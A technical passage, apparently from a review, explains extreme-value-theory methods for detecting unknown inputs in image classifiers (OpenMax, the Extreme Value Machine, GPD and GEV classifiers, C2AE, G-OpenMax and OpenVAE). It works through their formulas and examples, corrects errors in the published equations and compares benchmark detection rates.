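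The published pseudocode has the exponential in place of ωⱼ, which would lower the scores of typical inputs but not those of outliers. The accompanying text describes weighting by the Weibull distribution function, as in the formula here.

Suppose an input has scores of 6, 2 and 1 for three classes, and α is 3. The ordinary softmax gives the top class a probability of 98%. If the input's outlier probability is 0.9 for each of the top two classes, OpenMax subtracts 3.6 from the first score and 0.6 from the second, leaving scores of 2.4, 1.4 and 1. The 4.2 removed becomes the score of the unknown class, which receives a probability of 79%. If the input were typical of the top class, with an outlier probability of 0.1 for that class and 0.9 for the second, the top class would keep a probability of 97%.

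The activation vector contains more information than its highest score. For example, a photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the scores for other sharks and for whales. Fooling images look like noise or abstract patterns to people, but an algorithm has optimised them to receive a high score for one class. They usually don't raise the scores for related classes in the same way, so their vectors lie far from the class mean even when the softmax probability is close to one.

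Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an image classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The test set contained 50,000 images from known classes, 15,000 images from classes absent in training and 15,000 fooling images. They chose α = 10 and a tail size of η = 20 using held-out data. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly (4.3% of the test set) than a softmax that rejected images whose highest probability fell below the best cut-off. It handled 9,847 more images correctly than the unmodified network, which cannot reject anything.

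OpenMax also outperformed the 1-vs-Set machine, a linear classifier that confines each class between two parallel planes. OpenMax had an F-measure (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.595, compared with 0.407. It rejected fooling images far more reliably than photographs of unknown objects. For example, it classified an unknown subway train as a streetcar with a probability of 64%. A test without fooling images would therefore be harder for OpenMax.

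In the experiments, increasing the tail size η made OpenMax reject more unknown and fooling images, but beyond η = 20 it also rejected so many known images that the F-measure fell. Each class had roughly 1,000 to 1,300 training images, so the best tail, with 20 images, contained about 2% of them and a somewhat larger share of the correctly classified ones.

The optimum at η = 20 may reflect the preferred balance between the two kinds of error and not the quality of the fit, so it does not establish that extreme value theory holds for the 20 largest distances and fails below them. If the fitted curve follows the tail, an outlier probability of 0.5 falls at the median of the η largest distances. For a class with 1,000 usable images, 1% of them lie beyond that point when η is 20, and 5% when η is 100. A larger tail therefore lowers the effective cut-off distance even when the curve fits perfectly.

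Bendale and Boult considered placing a cut-off directly on the distance, but preferred a separate Weibull fit for each class because distances vary between classes. Setting each class's cut-off at a quantile of its own distances would also allow for this variation, but their experiments do not include this method.

Bendale and Boult report similar results with Euclidean distance, cosine distance and a combination of the two, which performed slightly better. They note that cosine distance alone does not give a compact abating probability, because it ignores vector length. Mundt and colleagues later computed the class means and Weibull fits from latent codes instead of activation vectors in their model, OpenVAE.

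### The Extreme Value Machine and the distance to other classes

A single mean represents a class poorly if its members form several groups. *The Extreme Value Machine* (Rudd, Jain and colleagues, 2015) instead fitted a Weibull distribution around every training point, using the distances from that point to the nearest members of other classes. The detector therefore estimates how far a class extends based on where neighbouring classes begin.

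For a training point xᵢ and a point xⱼ from another class, the margin is half the distance between them:

mᵢⱼ = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖/2

The Extreme Value Machine fits a Weibull distribution with scale λᵢ and shape κᵢ to the smallest margins of xᵢ; their number is the tail size. The probability that a new input x lies within the margin is

Ψᵢ(x) = exp[−(‖x − xᵢ‖/λᵢ)^κᵢ]

The probability that x belongs to a class is the largest Ψᵢ(x) among that class's training points, and the machine rejects x if no class's probability reaches a cut-off δ. The machine therefore has a compact abating probability by construction, at least with Euclidean distance.

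Rudd and colleagues justify the Weibull curve with the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. Because the negated margins cannot exceed zero, Rudd and colleagues conclude that the maximum must have a reversed Weibull limit, so the smallest margin has a Weibull limit. But a finite bound alone does not rule out the Gumbel limit, so the conclusion also needs the power condition on the tail.

To save memory, the machine drops a training point if another point of the same class already covers it with a probability of at least 0.5. In one experiment, this left 16,309 of the 64,817 points in the first 50 ImageNet classes.

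Rudd and colleagues first tested the Extreme Value Machine on OLETTER, a benchmark of letter images described by 16 numerical features. They chose 15 letters at random as known classes, added up to 11 unknown ones and repeated the draw 20 times. The machine scored slightly below the W-SVM, which must train two SVMs for every class, but it kept about a tenth as many vectors relative to training set size.

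The ImageNet experiment used 4,096 features from AlexNet and began with 50 known classes, then added more in groups of 50. The Extreme Value Machine clearly outperformed nearest non-outlier, which applies a cut-off to the distance from the class mean. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the Weibull fit, because the Extreme Value Machine used thousands of reference points and cosine similarity, while nearest non-outlier used one mean per class and Euclidean distance. Each method performed badly with the other's distance measure.

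The tail size that performed best in validation was 75 margins on OLETTER, or 0.5% of the 15,000 training points, and 33,998 on ImageNet, or about half of the training points. Rudd and colleagues acknowledge that the theory gives no principled rule for choosing the tail size, although this choice accounts for most of the variation in the machine's performance. They note that both tails contain about 0.17 points per dimension and class. The OLETTER figure counts all 26 letters; with only the 15 known ones, it would be 0.31. The limit theorems apply to the upper or lower extreme of a sample, and a tail containing about half the points extends far beyond that.

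### Objections to the Extreme Value Machine

Vignotto and Engelke object that the Extreme Value Machine fixes the smallest possible distance to another class at zero. If a gap separates two classes, their points can't be closer than that gap, so the distribution of margins starts at a positive value and a Weibull curve that starts at zero has the wrong endpoint. They also note that the machine fits the limit distribution for a single maximum to many of the largest negated margins, for which the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) would be the appropriate limit.

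The cut-off δ has no direct relation to the false-rejection rate. On OLETTER, Rudd and colleagues set it to half the openness of the test, which is about 0.07 with 15 known letters and all 26 in the test. Calculating openness requires the number of classes in the test, which a user would not know in practice. For ImageNet, they treated some known classes as unknown during validation and chose the cut-off that worked best. Vignotto and Engelke doubt this procedure as well, because known classes may not resemble the unknown ones that appear later.

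Their main objection is to using other classes to set the boundary, because the position of one known class relative to another gives no reason to expect that the space between them belongs to either. Suppose three narrow classes lie on a line at 0, 1 and 10. The class at 1 has a margin of about 0.5, and the class at 10 has a margin of about 4.5. An input at 2 falls outside the margin of its nearest class, but an input at 7 falls within the margin of the class at 10, though it is three times as far from any known data.

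Vignotto and Engelke demonstrated the problem with 600 simulated training points from three normal distributions in two dimensions. The unknown test points came from a fourth distribution, close to one known class but well separated from it. The Extreme Value Machine had an AUROC of 0.853, while the two classifiers they propose reached 0.997 and 0.999. Because they designed this example to expose the weakness, it shows that the failure can occur but doesn't measure how often it occurs on real data.

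### The GPD classifier

The alternative is to start from the test point and ignore the distances between known classes. Let D be the distance from a test point x₀ to a random training point in p dimensions. Where the training density is continuous and positive, the probability that D falls below a small δ is, as before, proportional to both that density and δ^p. Dividing by the same probability for a slightly larger distance c removes the unknown density:

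P(D < δ | D < c) ≈ (δ/c)^p

The excesses of −D over the threshold −c therefore follow a GPD with scale c/p and shape ξ = −1/p, and −D has an upper endpoint of zero. The shape does not depend on the density of known data around x₀, as long as that density is positive.

To estimate ξ, sort the distances from x₀ to the n training points as D₍₁₎ ≤ D₍₂₎ ≤ … and use the k smallest, with D₍ₖ₊₁₎ in the role of c. Because the endpoint is fixed at zero, the scale follows from the shape and the threshold, and maximum likelihood gives a simple average:

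ξ̂ = (1/k) Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ log(D₍ᵢ₎/D₍ₖ₊₁₎)

For a known point, ξ̂ approaches −1/p as the training set grows, provided that k also grows and k/n approaches zero. If a gap separates x₀ from all known data, even the nearest training points lie at about the width of the gap, so the ratios approach one and ξ̂ approaches zero. For example, if all k nearest points lie between 10 and 11 units away, ξ̂ is between −0.095 and zero, far from the −0.5 expected of a known point in two dimensions.

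The GPD classifier first checks whether pξ̂ is close to −1, as expected for a known point, or closer to zero. Under the standard theory of this estimator, pξ̂ has a standard deviation of about 1/√k for known points, or 0.22 for k = 20. Vignotto and Engelke give the variance as one, omitting the factor 1/k, but their algorithm does not use this value.

A point can pass the first check even where known data are very rare, so the classifier adds a second one. From the fitted tail it computes the radius of a ball around x₀ that should contain a share 1/n of the known distribution:

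r = D₍ₖ₊₁₎ k^ξ̂

A large radius indicates a low density of known data, and the classifier rejects x₀ if r exceeds a cut-off.

Vignotto and Engelke set the cut-offs for both checks by treating each training point in turn as if it were new. Each check may reject half of the intended share of these points, so together the checks reject at most that share. This addresses their complaint about the Extreme Value Machine, since known data now determine the false-rejection rate. Extreme value theory supplies the scores, but the cut-offs are ordinary quantiles of the training scores.

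The first check becomes less informative in many dimensions. In 60 dimensions, ξ̂ reaches the value expected of a known point, −0.017, when the k nearest distances are on average only 1.7% shorter than the next one. An unknown point could easily produce such a small spread in a finite sample. If the known data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, they would also violate the assumption about the density, and the expected shape would depend on the dimension of the surface.

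### The GEV classifier and results on real data

Vignotto and Engelke's other proposal, the GEV classifier, uses only the distance to the nearest training point. It computes this distance for every training point, negates the distances and fits a reversed Weibull distribution with its endpoint at zero. For a new input, the fitted distribution function gives the probability that a known point would lie farther from its nearest neighbour than the input does. The classifier rejects the input if this probability is below the intended false-rejection rate.

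The fit pools points from dense and sparse regions. Nearest neighbours are usually closer in dense regions, so the Weibull scale varies from point to point, and a single curve is exact only if the density is constant. The fit also cannot change how inputs are ranked, because it applies the same increasing curve to every distance. The plain distance to the nearest training point would therefore give the same AUROC of 0.999 in the simulation.

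On OLETTER, the GPD classifier had the highest F-measure, and the GEV classifier was competitive with the Extreme Value Machine. All three outperformed a one-class SVM, even though Vignotto and Engelke tuned the SVM with examples of unknown letters. They used the cut-off rule that depends on openness for all the methods, so this comparison does not test control of the false-rejection rate.

One medical example used healthy patients as the training data and patients with thyroid disease as the unknown inputs. The test set contained 250 patients from each group, described by 21 features. The AUROC was 0.931 for the GPD classifier, 0.912 for the one-class SVM and 0.897 for the GEV classifier. The Extreme Value Machine could not be used because it needs at least two known classes.

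With 250 patients in each group, each of these values has a standard error of roughly 0.013, so the order of the three is uncertain. Vignotto and Engelke reported the GPD classifier's result at the best of five values of k and the SVM's at its best settings, so both results are somewhat optimistic, while the GEV classifier had nothing to tune. The GPD classifier performed well over a wide range of k and did best at fairly small values, as the theory suggests.

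### Reconstruction errors in C2AE

Extreme value theory can also model an autoencoder's reconstruction error, the difference between an input and its reconstruction. A network that has learned to reconstruct known images may reconstruct unknown ones badly, although it can also reconstruct them well. *C2AE* (Oza and Patel, 2019) makes the reconstruction depend on the class to widen the gap between the errors on known and unknown images. Its autoencoder encodes each input as a single point and has no prior over the latent space, so it is not variational.

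Oza and Patel train their model in two stages. They first train an encoder and a classifier on the known classes, then freeze both and train a decoder that receives the latent vector z and a class label. Small networks map the label to two vectors, γ and β, which transform z into γ ⊙ z + β, where ⊙ is elementwise multiplication.

The decoder learns to reproduce the input when given the correct label and to produce an image from another class when given a wrong one, so the output for a wrong label differs strongly from the input. At test time the decoder tries every known label, which takes k passes per image for k known classes. If any label yields a small reconstruction error, the system accepts the input and returns the classifier's prediction. An unknown input should have a large error for every label.

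The wrong labels also provide substitute data for setting the cut-off. Oza and Patel fit one GPD to the largest errors under correct labels and another to the negated smallest errors under wrong labels. To decide where each tail begins, they look for the threshold above which the mean excess follows a straight line. They then choose the cut-off t that minimises

(1 − pᵤ) P(match error > t) + pᵤ P(non-match error < t)

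where pᵤ is the assumed share of unknown inputs. They insert the fitted GPD probabilities without multiplying by the share of errors in each tail. This leaves the best t unchanged only if the two tails contain equal shares.

The method controls false rejections and also estimates how many unknown inputs the detector will accept. This estimate is valid only if real unknown inputs produce errors like those of known inputs given wrong labels. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Oza and Patel found the two error distributions looked similar. The unknown inputs were other digits from the same photographs, so similar errors were more likely than they would be with unrelated images.

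They compared AUROC on several datasets, averaged over five random choices of known classes. MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR10 each had six known and four unknown classes. CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 each had four known classes from CIFAR10, with 10 and 50 unknown classes from CIFAR100, respectively. TinyImageNet had 20 known and 180 unknown classes. The values for the earlier methods come from Neal and colleagues (2018), who introduced this protocol.

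| Dataset | Softmax | OpenMax | G-OpenMax | C2AE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.978 | 0.981 | 0.984 | 0.989 |
| SVHN | 0.886 | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.922 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.677 | 0.695 | 0.675 | 0.895 |
| CIFAR+10 | 0.816 | 0.817 | 0.827 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR+50 | 0.805 | 0.796 | 0.819 | 0.937 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.580 | 0.748 |

The GPD affects only C2AE's cut-off, so C2AE's large advantage on the photographs comes from its class-conditioned reconstruction. OpenMax's Weibull fits do affect the ranking, but OpenMax stays within 0.02 of the plain softmax on every dataset.

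In a separate experiment on photographs of faces, Oza and Patel tested the GPD cut-off by treating 12 people as known and adding between 18 and 5,705 unknown people. The GPD cut-off with pᵤ = 0.5 gave a higher F-measure than a cut-off estimated directly from the same network's raw reconstruction errors. They do not say how they estimated the raw cut-off, so part of the gain may come from a different balance between rejecting known people and accepting unknown ones. Setting pᵤ to half the openness improved the result slightly more, but required knowing the number of unknown classes.

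### Generated unknowns in G-OpenMax

Ge, Demyanov and colleagues (2017) generated examples of unknown inputs to make up for the lack of real ones. Their method, G-OpenMax, trains a generative adversarial network on images from the known classes. In such a network, a generator produces images and a second network learns to distinguish them from real ones. Ge and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on generated images as examples of an unknown class, then applied OpenMax.

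The classifier is thus trained directly to recognize the unknown class, whereas ordinary OpenMax computes that class's score from what it subtracts from the other classes' scores. In Oza and Patel's comparison, the change raised OpenMax's AUROC by 0.002 to 0.023 on five of the six datasets. On CIFAR10, the AUROC fell from 0.695 to 0.675, a drop smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.03 across choices of known classes. Training a generator only on known classes provides no information about which unknown objects will appear, so its images may cover little of what the detector must reject.

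## How is the boundary of the known data fitted in a latent space?

OpenVAE sets its boundary after training, without changing the network's weights or needing unknown inputs. For each known class, it computes a mean code and three numbers that describe the tail of the latent distances. It then either keeps the classifier's prediction for an input or rejects the input as unknown, whereas OpenMax adjusts the classifier's scores.

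### The procedure step by step

Mundt and colleagues fit the boundary in four steps:

1. Encode every training input, let the classifier predict its class, and keep only the inputs that it classifies correctly.
2. Represent each of these inputs by its expected code, which is the mean μ(x) of the encoder's Gaussian. Average the expected codes of each class c to obtain the class mean z̄_c.
3. Compute the cosine distance from every expected code in the class to z̄_c.
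4. Fit a Weibull distribution to the largest 5% of these distances. The fit gives a shift τ, a shape κ and a scale λ for the class.

A new input then goes through two more steps:

5. Encode the input and measure its distance d to each class mean. Convert each distance into an outlier probability with the fitted Weibull distribution function of that class, ω = 1 − exp{−[(d − τ)/λ]^κ} if d exceeds τ, and ω = 0 otherwise.
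6. Take the smallest ω over all classes. If it exceeds the rejection threshold Ω, the input counts as unknown.

In the pseudocode of their workshop study, Mundt and colleagues treat step 4 as a single operation that takes the distances and the tail size η and returns the three parameters. Maximum likelihood is the usual method for such a fit. If the shift is fixed and the k largest distances exceed it by y₁, …, y_k, the best scale for a given shape is

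λ = [(1/k) Σᵢ yᵢ^κ]^(1/κ)

and a computer can search for the best κ. Estimating the shift along with the other two parameters is harder. For any κ below one, the likelihood grows without limit as τ approaches the smallest distance in the tail, so an unrestricted fit can break down. Setting τ to the largest distance outside the tail avoids this problem, and the fitted curve then describes only the top 5%.

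### Why each step takes this form

The aggregate posterior has a cluster for each class, and fitting each one separately avoids the need for a single formula for all of them. This works only if training keeps the classes apart. In the preprint, Mundt and colleagues divide the Kullback–Leibler penalty by the number of latent dimensions and weight it by β = 0.1. With 60 dimensions, a unit of the penalty counts 1/600 as much as a unit of classification loss, which lets the classifier separate the classes. They also add random noise to the training images to limit overfitting. An overfitted encoder could place training images closer to their class means than it places new images of the same class, which would make the boundary too tight.

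Mundt and colleagues consider a code an outlier if its distance is extreme compared with those of correctly predicted inputs. The code of a misclassified input lies on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary, often among the codes of another class. A few such inputs could distort the fit because their distances tend to fall in the tail. If 100 of the 6,000 training images in a class were misclassified and their codes lay far from the mean, their distances would make up a third of the 300 largest.

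The expected code gives each training input a single fixed position, but at test time the method in the journal article draws z at random from q(z|x), and a random code usually lies farther from the class mean than the expected code does. Suppose an expected code has length 5 and a cosine distance of 0.10, and the encoder's standard deviation is 0.3 in each of 60 coordinates. The random part adds about 60 × 0.09 = 5.4 to the squared length but, on average, nothing in the direction of the class mean. The cosine falls from 0.90 to about 0.82, and the distance rises to 0.18. In the preprint, Mundt and colleagues average their detection scores over 100 random codes per input. This makes the scores less noisy but does not remove the shift, since nearly all the random codes lie farther from the class mean than the expected code.

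The workshop pseudocode avoids the mismatch by also using random codes for the fit. Encoding new inputs by their expected codes would avoid it too.

Mundt and colleagues chose cosine distance because it reduces each code to one number, so each class needs only a one-dimensional Weibull distribution. They report that this "seems to be sufficient" in their experiments. A distance computed separately for each latent coordinate would require a distribution over 60 numbers.

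They take the Weibull distribution from earlier work on open-set recognition, where it performed well on deep-network features and gave a probability of membership that falls with distance from known data. They describe it as heavy-tailed, which in extreme value theory normally means that ξ is positive, but the Weibull distribution has ξ = 0. Its tail is heavier than an exponential one when κ is below one and lighter when κ is above one.

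OpenMax uses the 20 largest distances of every class, whereas OpenVAE uses a share η of each class's distances. The tail size therefore adjusts to the class size, which is useful when a model learns new classes over time. Mundt and colleagues interpret η as a prior belief about how many outliers the training data contain. They do not derive its value of 5% from the data, for example by checking where the tail begins to follow an extreme value distribution.

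Step 6 uses the smallest outlier probability because a known input needs to be close to only one class mean. A shoe, for example, should be far from the mean code for shirts. The nearest class may not give the smallest ω, because some classes spread more widely than others. Suppose a code lies 0.16 from the mean of a compact class, with ω = 0.73, and 0.30 from the mean of a broad class with τ = 0.28, λ = 0.10 and κ = 1.5. The broad class gives ω = 0.09, so OpenVAE accepts the input at Ω = 0.5. The decision does not use the classifier's prediction, so the classifier could still assign the input to the compact class, whose own boundary would have excluded it.

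### A worked example

For example, a class might have τ = 0.10, λ = 0.05 and κ = 1.5, with exactly 5% of its known inputs farther than 0.10 from the class mean. A distance of 0.16 exceeds the shift τ by 0.06, which is 1.2 times the scale λ. Raising 1.2 to the power κ = 1.5 gives 1.31, so ω = 1 − e^(−1.31) = 0.73.

| Latent distance d | (d − τ)/λ | Outlier probability ω | Known inputs farther out |
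|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.12 | 0.4 | 0.22 | 3.9% |
| 0.16 | 1.2 | 0.73 | 1.3% |
| 0.22 | 2.4 | 0.98 | 0.12% |

The last column is 1 − ω multiplied by 5%, because the curve describes only the largest 5% of distances. An outlier probability of 0.73 means that 27% of the distances *in the tail* are larger, which is about 1.3% of the distances for all known inputs in the class. Treating ω as the distribution function of all known distances would overestimate that share by a factor of 20.

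ω is not the probability that the input is unknown. That probability also depends on how common unknown inputs are and where the encoder places them, and the fit contains no information about either.

### From the rejection threshold to the false-rejection rate

The same reasoning gives the false-rejection rate for any rejection threshold. A known input has a distance above τ with probability η. If the Weibull curve fits the tail exactly, ω is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for these inputs, so it exceeds Ω with probability 1 − Ω. Multiplying the two probabilities gives

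false-rejection rate = η(1 − Ω)

For η = 0.05 and Ω = 0.01, the values that Mundt and colleagues use to filter generated images, the rejection rate is 0.05 × 0.99 = 4.95%. The preprint calls this Ω aggressive. It rejects nearly the entire tail, but the tail is only 5% of the class.

To aim for a false-rejection rate p below η, one can set Ω = 1 − p/η. The corresponding cut-off on the distance itself is

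q = τ + λ[log(η/p)]^(1/κ)

In the example, a target of 1% requires Ω = 0.8 and a cut-off of 0.169, while a target of 0.1% requires Ω = 0.98 and a cut-off of 0.224. For κ = 1, the formula is the same as for a generalized Pareto tail with ξ = 0.

At Ω = 0.01 the cut-off is 0.1023, barely above the shift, τ = 0.10. The scale and shape hardly affect it, so the boundary depends almost entirely on where the tail begins. If the fit placed τ at 0.09, the cut-off would fall to about 0.092, inside the range of the central 95% of known inputs, and the false-rejection rate would exceed 5%.

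Mundt and colleagues stress that their detector accepts known inputs across a wide range of Ω, whereas detectors based on entropy or likelihood depend heavily on the cut-off. For known inputs, some of this stability follows from the definition of ω, which assigns 0 to every distance below τ. With a 5% tail, no choice of Ω can therefore reject more than 5% of the correctly classified training inputs. The definition does not guarantee a large separation from unknown inputs, because their distances need not exceed τ.

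The formula η(1 − Ω) applies to the correctly classified inputs of a single class. Taking the minimum over several classes can only lower ω and therefore the false-rejection rate. Misclassified known inputs raise the rate because the fit leaves them out. In the clothing experiment, about 9% of the held-out garment images are misclassified. If the detector rejected a fifth of those and 4.95% of the rest, its overall false-rejection rate would be 6.3%.

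Held-out inputs can also lie farther from the class means than the training inputs used for the fit, and using random codes at test time increases these distances further. In the example, a shift from 0.10 to 0.18 would raise ω from 0 to about 0.87. For these reasons, the formula is a poor substitute for measuring the false-rejection rate on validation data.

In their detection experiments, Mundt and colleagues set Ω by the 95% validation rule described earlier. The workshop study combines this rule with a 5% tail. If the fit had held exactly for a single class, the rule would have given Ω = 0. If the rule gives a clearly positive Ω, more than 5% of the validation data lie beyond the fitted shifts. Choosing Ω this way corrects the overall false-rejection rate, but individual classes may still have higher or lower rates.

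### Errors in the printed formulas

The formula for ω in step 5 is the standard Weibull distribution function. In both the preprint and the workshop study, Mundt and colleagues print a different expression:

1 − exp(−|d − τ|/λ)^κ

The exponent κ should apply only to the ratio |d − τ|/λ, with the minus sign in front, but here it stands outside the exponential. As written, the expression equals 1 − exp(−κ|d − τ|/λ), an exponential distribution in which κ only changes the scale. Applying κ to everything in the brackets doesn't work either, because that includes the minus sign, and a negative number raised to the power 1.5 is not a real number.

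For distances of 0.12, 0.16 and 0.22, the literal reading gives 0.45, 0.83 and 0.97, while the Weibull distribution gives 0.22, 0.73 and 0.98. Both put distances within a class in the same order. But κ differs between classes, so the misplaced exponent can change which class has the smallest ω, and therefore how inputs from different classes rank.

The absolute value |d − τ|, which also appears in the journal article, causes a more serious problem. It treats a distance below the shift τ the same as one equally far above it, so codes near the centre of a class are scored as more outlying than codes at the edge of its tail. In the example, with κ placed correctly, a distance of 0.08 receives the same ω as 0.12, and a code pointing exactly along the class mean receives ω = 0.94.

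At Ω = 0.01, this version would accept only distances between 0.0977 and 0.1023, so it would reject nearly all the known inputs of the class, including the most typical ones. Setting ω to zero below τ solves the problem. The absolute value would be harmless only if τ lay below every distance in the class, but then the fit would no longer be limited to the tail, as intended.

The third discrepancy is in the decision rule. In the workshop study, Mundt and colleagues reject an input if ω exceeds Ω for "any" class, which means using the largest ω. A shirt would then be rejected for being far from the mean code for shoes. With ten well-separated classes, the rule would reject almost every known input unless Ω were extremely close to one. But the curves in the same study show known clothing being accepted over a wide range of Ω, so the results are very unlikely to have come from this rule. Replacing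 "any" with "all" would make the rule equivalent to using the smallest ω, as the journal article does.

The workshop pseudocode also gives the distance as the norm of a difference, which normally means Euclidean distance, although the text specifies cosine distance. The two have different scales, so parameters fitted with one cannot be used with the other. A reimplementation should use the same distance for the class fits and for new inputs.

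### Filtering generated training data

The boundary has a second use in continual learning, where a model learns a sequence of tasks with access only to the current task's data. A network trained on shirts and then on trousers tends to lose what it learned about shirts. This is called catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference. Generative replay counters it by having the model generate its own examples of the old classes.

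Before each new task, the old model draws a latent vector z from the prior p(z). Its decoder turns z into an image x′, and its classifier supplies a label y′. The model then trains on real and generated examples together, with the objective

L_t = ½ · (1/N_t) Σ L(x, y) + ½ · (1/N′_t) Σ L(x′, y′)

where L is the objective for a single example, N_t is the number of real examples in the new task and N′_t is the number of generated ones. Each group contributes half, however many classes it contains. If ten classes arrive in pairs, the final round gives the two new classes the same total weight as the eight old ones.

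Draws from the prior can land in regions with few training codes, such as the gap between two classes. The decoder may then produce an image that resembles neither class. The next model trains on that image and later generates examples of its own, so errors accumulate from one task to the next. Other methods avoid this by training a separate encoder or generator for each task, but Mundt and colleagues wanted to keep a single model.

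Before decoding a draw z, OpenVAE computes its smallest ω over the known classes and discards z if that value exceeds Ω = 0.01. It decodes and classifies only the accepted draws. Mundt and colleagues show that generated digits and flowers become less clear and harder to assign to a class as ω increases. The filter also improved final classification accuracy in their continual-learning experiments.

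They argue that the extra computation is negligible, because a computer can draw and check latent vectors in large batches, while decoding them requires running a deep network. Whether it is negligible depends on how many draws the filter accepts. A standard normal distribution has no preferred direction, so the chance of accepting a draw depends on the width of the cone around each class mean. The cut-off of 0.1023 from the worked example corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. In two latent dimensions, such a cone covers 14.5% of all directions. In 60 dimensions, ten such cones together would contain fewer than one draw in 10²¹.

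The worked example is invented, but the calculation limits the possible boundaries of a usable 60-dimensional model. To accept one draw in 1,000 for each class, the cut-off would have to be about 0.61. Boundaries that wide are more likely if the fit uses random codes, as in the workshop study, than if it uses expected codes. The encoder can leave some latent coordinates unused, giving them a mean near zero and a standard deviation near one for every input. These coordinates add almost nothing to the distances between expected codes but do add to the distance of a random code or a draw from the prior, so a boundary fitted to expected codes may exclude nearly all draws.

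The filter limits the draws to a region but does not make them follow the aggregate posterior within it. In 60 dimensions, far more directions lie near the edge of a cone than near its centre, so with a cut-off of 0.61, half of the accepted draws would have a cosine distance above 0.59. If most real codes of the class lay much closer to the mean, the model would mainly rehearse unusual examples.

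Cosine distance also ignores the length of a draw. This matters little in 60 dimensions, where nearly all draws have a length close to 7.7. But in two dimensions, about 12% of draws lie within 0.5 of the origin, where the cones of all the classes meet. The filter accepts such a draw if it points in the right direction, even when a small step would take it into another class.

OpenVAE has to repeat the fit after each task because training changes the encoder. The training set contains real images of the newest classes and generated images of the older ones, so the new boundary for an old class is fitted to generated images that passed the previous boundary. If the previous boundary excluded a genuine but unusual type of shoe, the model would not rehearse it, and the next fit would include no examples of it either.

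## How well did the latent-space method detect unknown data?

Most of the evidence comes from two studies by Mundt and colleagues, a 2019 workshop paper and a 2022 journal article. In both, a model learned one dataset and was then tested on others. Every cut-off kept 95% of the validation data, and each criterion then rejected between 4% and 6% of new inputs from the dataset the model had learned. The criteria's detection rates can therefore be compared at nearly the same false-rejection rate.

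### Three models trained on clothing

In the workshop study, Mundt and colleagues trained three kinds of model on FashionMNIST:

- The plain classifier has no latent distribution, so the Weibull fit uses the features in its last layer before the class scores.
- The variational classifier encodes each image as a Gaussian in 60 latent dimensions and classifies the codes, but has no decoder.
- The joint generative model adds a decoder that reconstructs the image.

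All three used a 14-layer wide residual network, a common type of image network, with cosine distance and a 5% tail. They correctly classified 93.4% to 93.7% of the known test images, so none of them improved detection by classifying known images less accurately.

The unknown data came from six other datasets, including two not yet mentioned. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, and AudioMNIST contains spoken digits converted into images of their sound frequencies. The table gives the share of unknown inputs detected by entropy, followed by the share detected by the latent fit.

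| Unknown data | Plain classifier | Variational classifier | Joint generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 38.36% / 63.29% | 50.51% / 67.42% | 54.58% / 91.13% |
| KMNIST | 48.82% / 76.97% | 72.23% / 84.51% | 56.31% / 88.34% |
| AudioMNIST | 51.28% / 77.96% | 74.03% / 87.20% | 55.87% / 92.23% |
| CIFAR10 | 23.75% / 38.78% | 43.64% / 47.13% | 48.69% / 92.96% |
| CIFAR100 | 25.27% / 40.23% | 45.39% / 47.87% | 53.03% / 93.36% |
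| SVHN | 18.21% / 30.65% | 28.79% / 32.06% | 38.87% / 88.82% |

The latent-space method detected more unknown data than entropy did in every comparison. Without a decoder, it detected only 47.13% of the colour photographs in CIFAR10, and adding the decoder raised this to 92.96%. On KMNIST and AudioMNIST, the decoder improved the method's detection rate by only four to five percentage points and made entropy-based detection considerably worse.

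Mundt and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra information that the decoder keeps in the codes. This fits the pattern in the table, but they did not test the explanation separately. The pattern does not hold for models trained on MNIST, where the latent fit detected more unknown inputs with the variational classifier than with the joint model on five of the six datasets. On FashionMNIST, for example, it detected 99.86% with the variational classifier and 96.60% with the joint model.

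### Where the latent fit did worse

Mundt and colleagues write that the latent fit outperformed prediction uncertainty "in all cases", but their table shows five exceptions in 54 comparisons. With the plain classifier trained on MNIST, entropy detected 91.06% of CIFAR10 and the latent fit detected 87.62%. Entropy also detected more of CIFAR100, SVHN and AudioMNIST with the same classifier, and more of SVHN with the joint model trained on MNIST. The exceptions are few and the largest difference is four percentage points, so they do not overturn the general result.

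The joint model had its lowest detection rate when it was trained on SVHN, the photographed house numbers, and tested on MNIST. It detected 70.68% of MNIST, compared with at least 93% of every other dataset. The two classifiers without a decoder detected only 23.48% and 24.93% of MNIST.

Whether 70.68% is a poor result depends on the task. SVHN and MNIST both contain the digits 0 to 9, so a handwritten 7 belongs to a known class in an unfamiliar style. A novelty detector should flag it, while an open-set recogniser should accept it and classify it as a 7. Mundt and colleagues count every accepted digit as a miss and do not report how many of them the classifier labelled correctly.

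They also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units on each pass and averages the results, here over 50 passes. Dropout raised the joint SVHN model's detection of MNIST from 70.68% to 100%, but lowered its detection of the other five datasets. Detection of FashionMNIST, for example, fell from 99.13% to 93.53%.

Dropout also narrowed the gap between the variational classifier and the joint model. When the classifier was trained on clothing, dropout raised the latent fit's detection of CIFAR10 from 47.13% to 81.84%. With dropout, the classifier slightly outperformed the joint model on MNIST, KMNIST and AudioMNIST, but it remained far behind on SVHN, at 58.73% compared with the joint model's 94.51%. Dropout can therefore improve the latent fit without a decoder, although the decoder helped more with photographs.

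### Comparison with reconstruction error

In the journal article, Mundt and colleagues also tested reconstruction error, which was the likelihood criterion in the opening clothing experiment. They compared OpenVAE to a classifier paired with a separate variational autoencoder trained without labels. The table shows detection rates after training on FashionMNIST.

| Unknown data | Entropy, joint model | Reconstruction, joint model | Latent fit, separate classifier | Latent fit, OpenVAE |
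|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 66.91% | 0.601% | 96.22% | 96.23% |
| KMNIST | 56.14% | 28.69% | 91.51% | 96.07% |
| AudioMNIST | 61.86% | 63.00% | 93.00% | 94.76% |
| CIFAR10 | 43.98% | 99.67% | 71.82% | 96.15% |
| CIFAR100 | 46.59% | 98.91% | 72.08% | 95.94% |
| SVHN | 37.85% | 98.56% | 73.85% | 96.84% |

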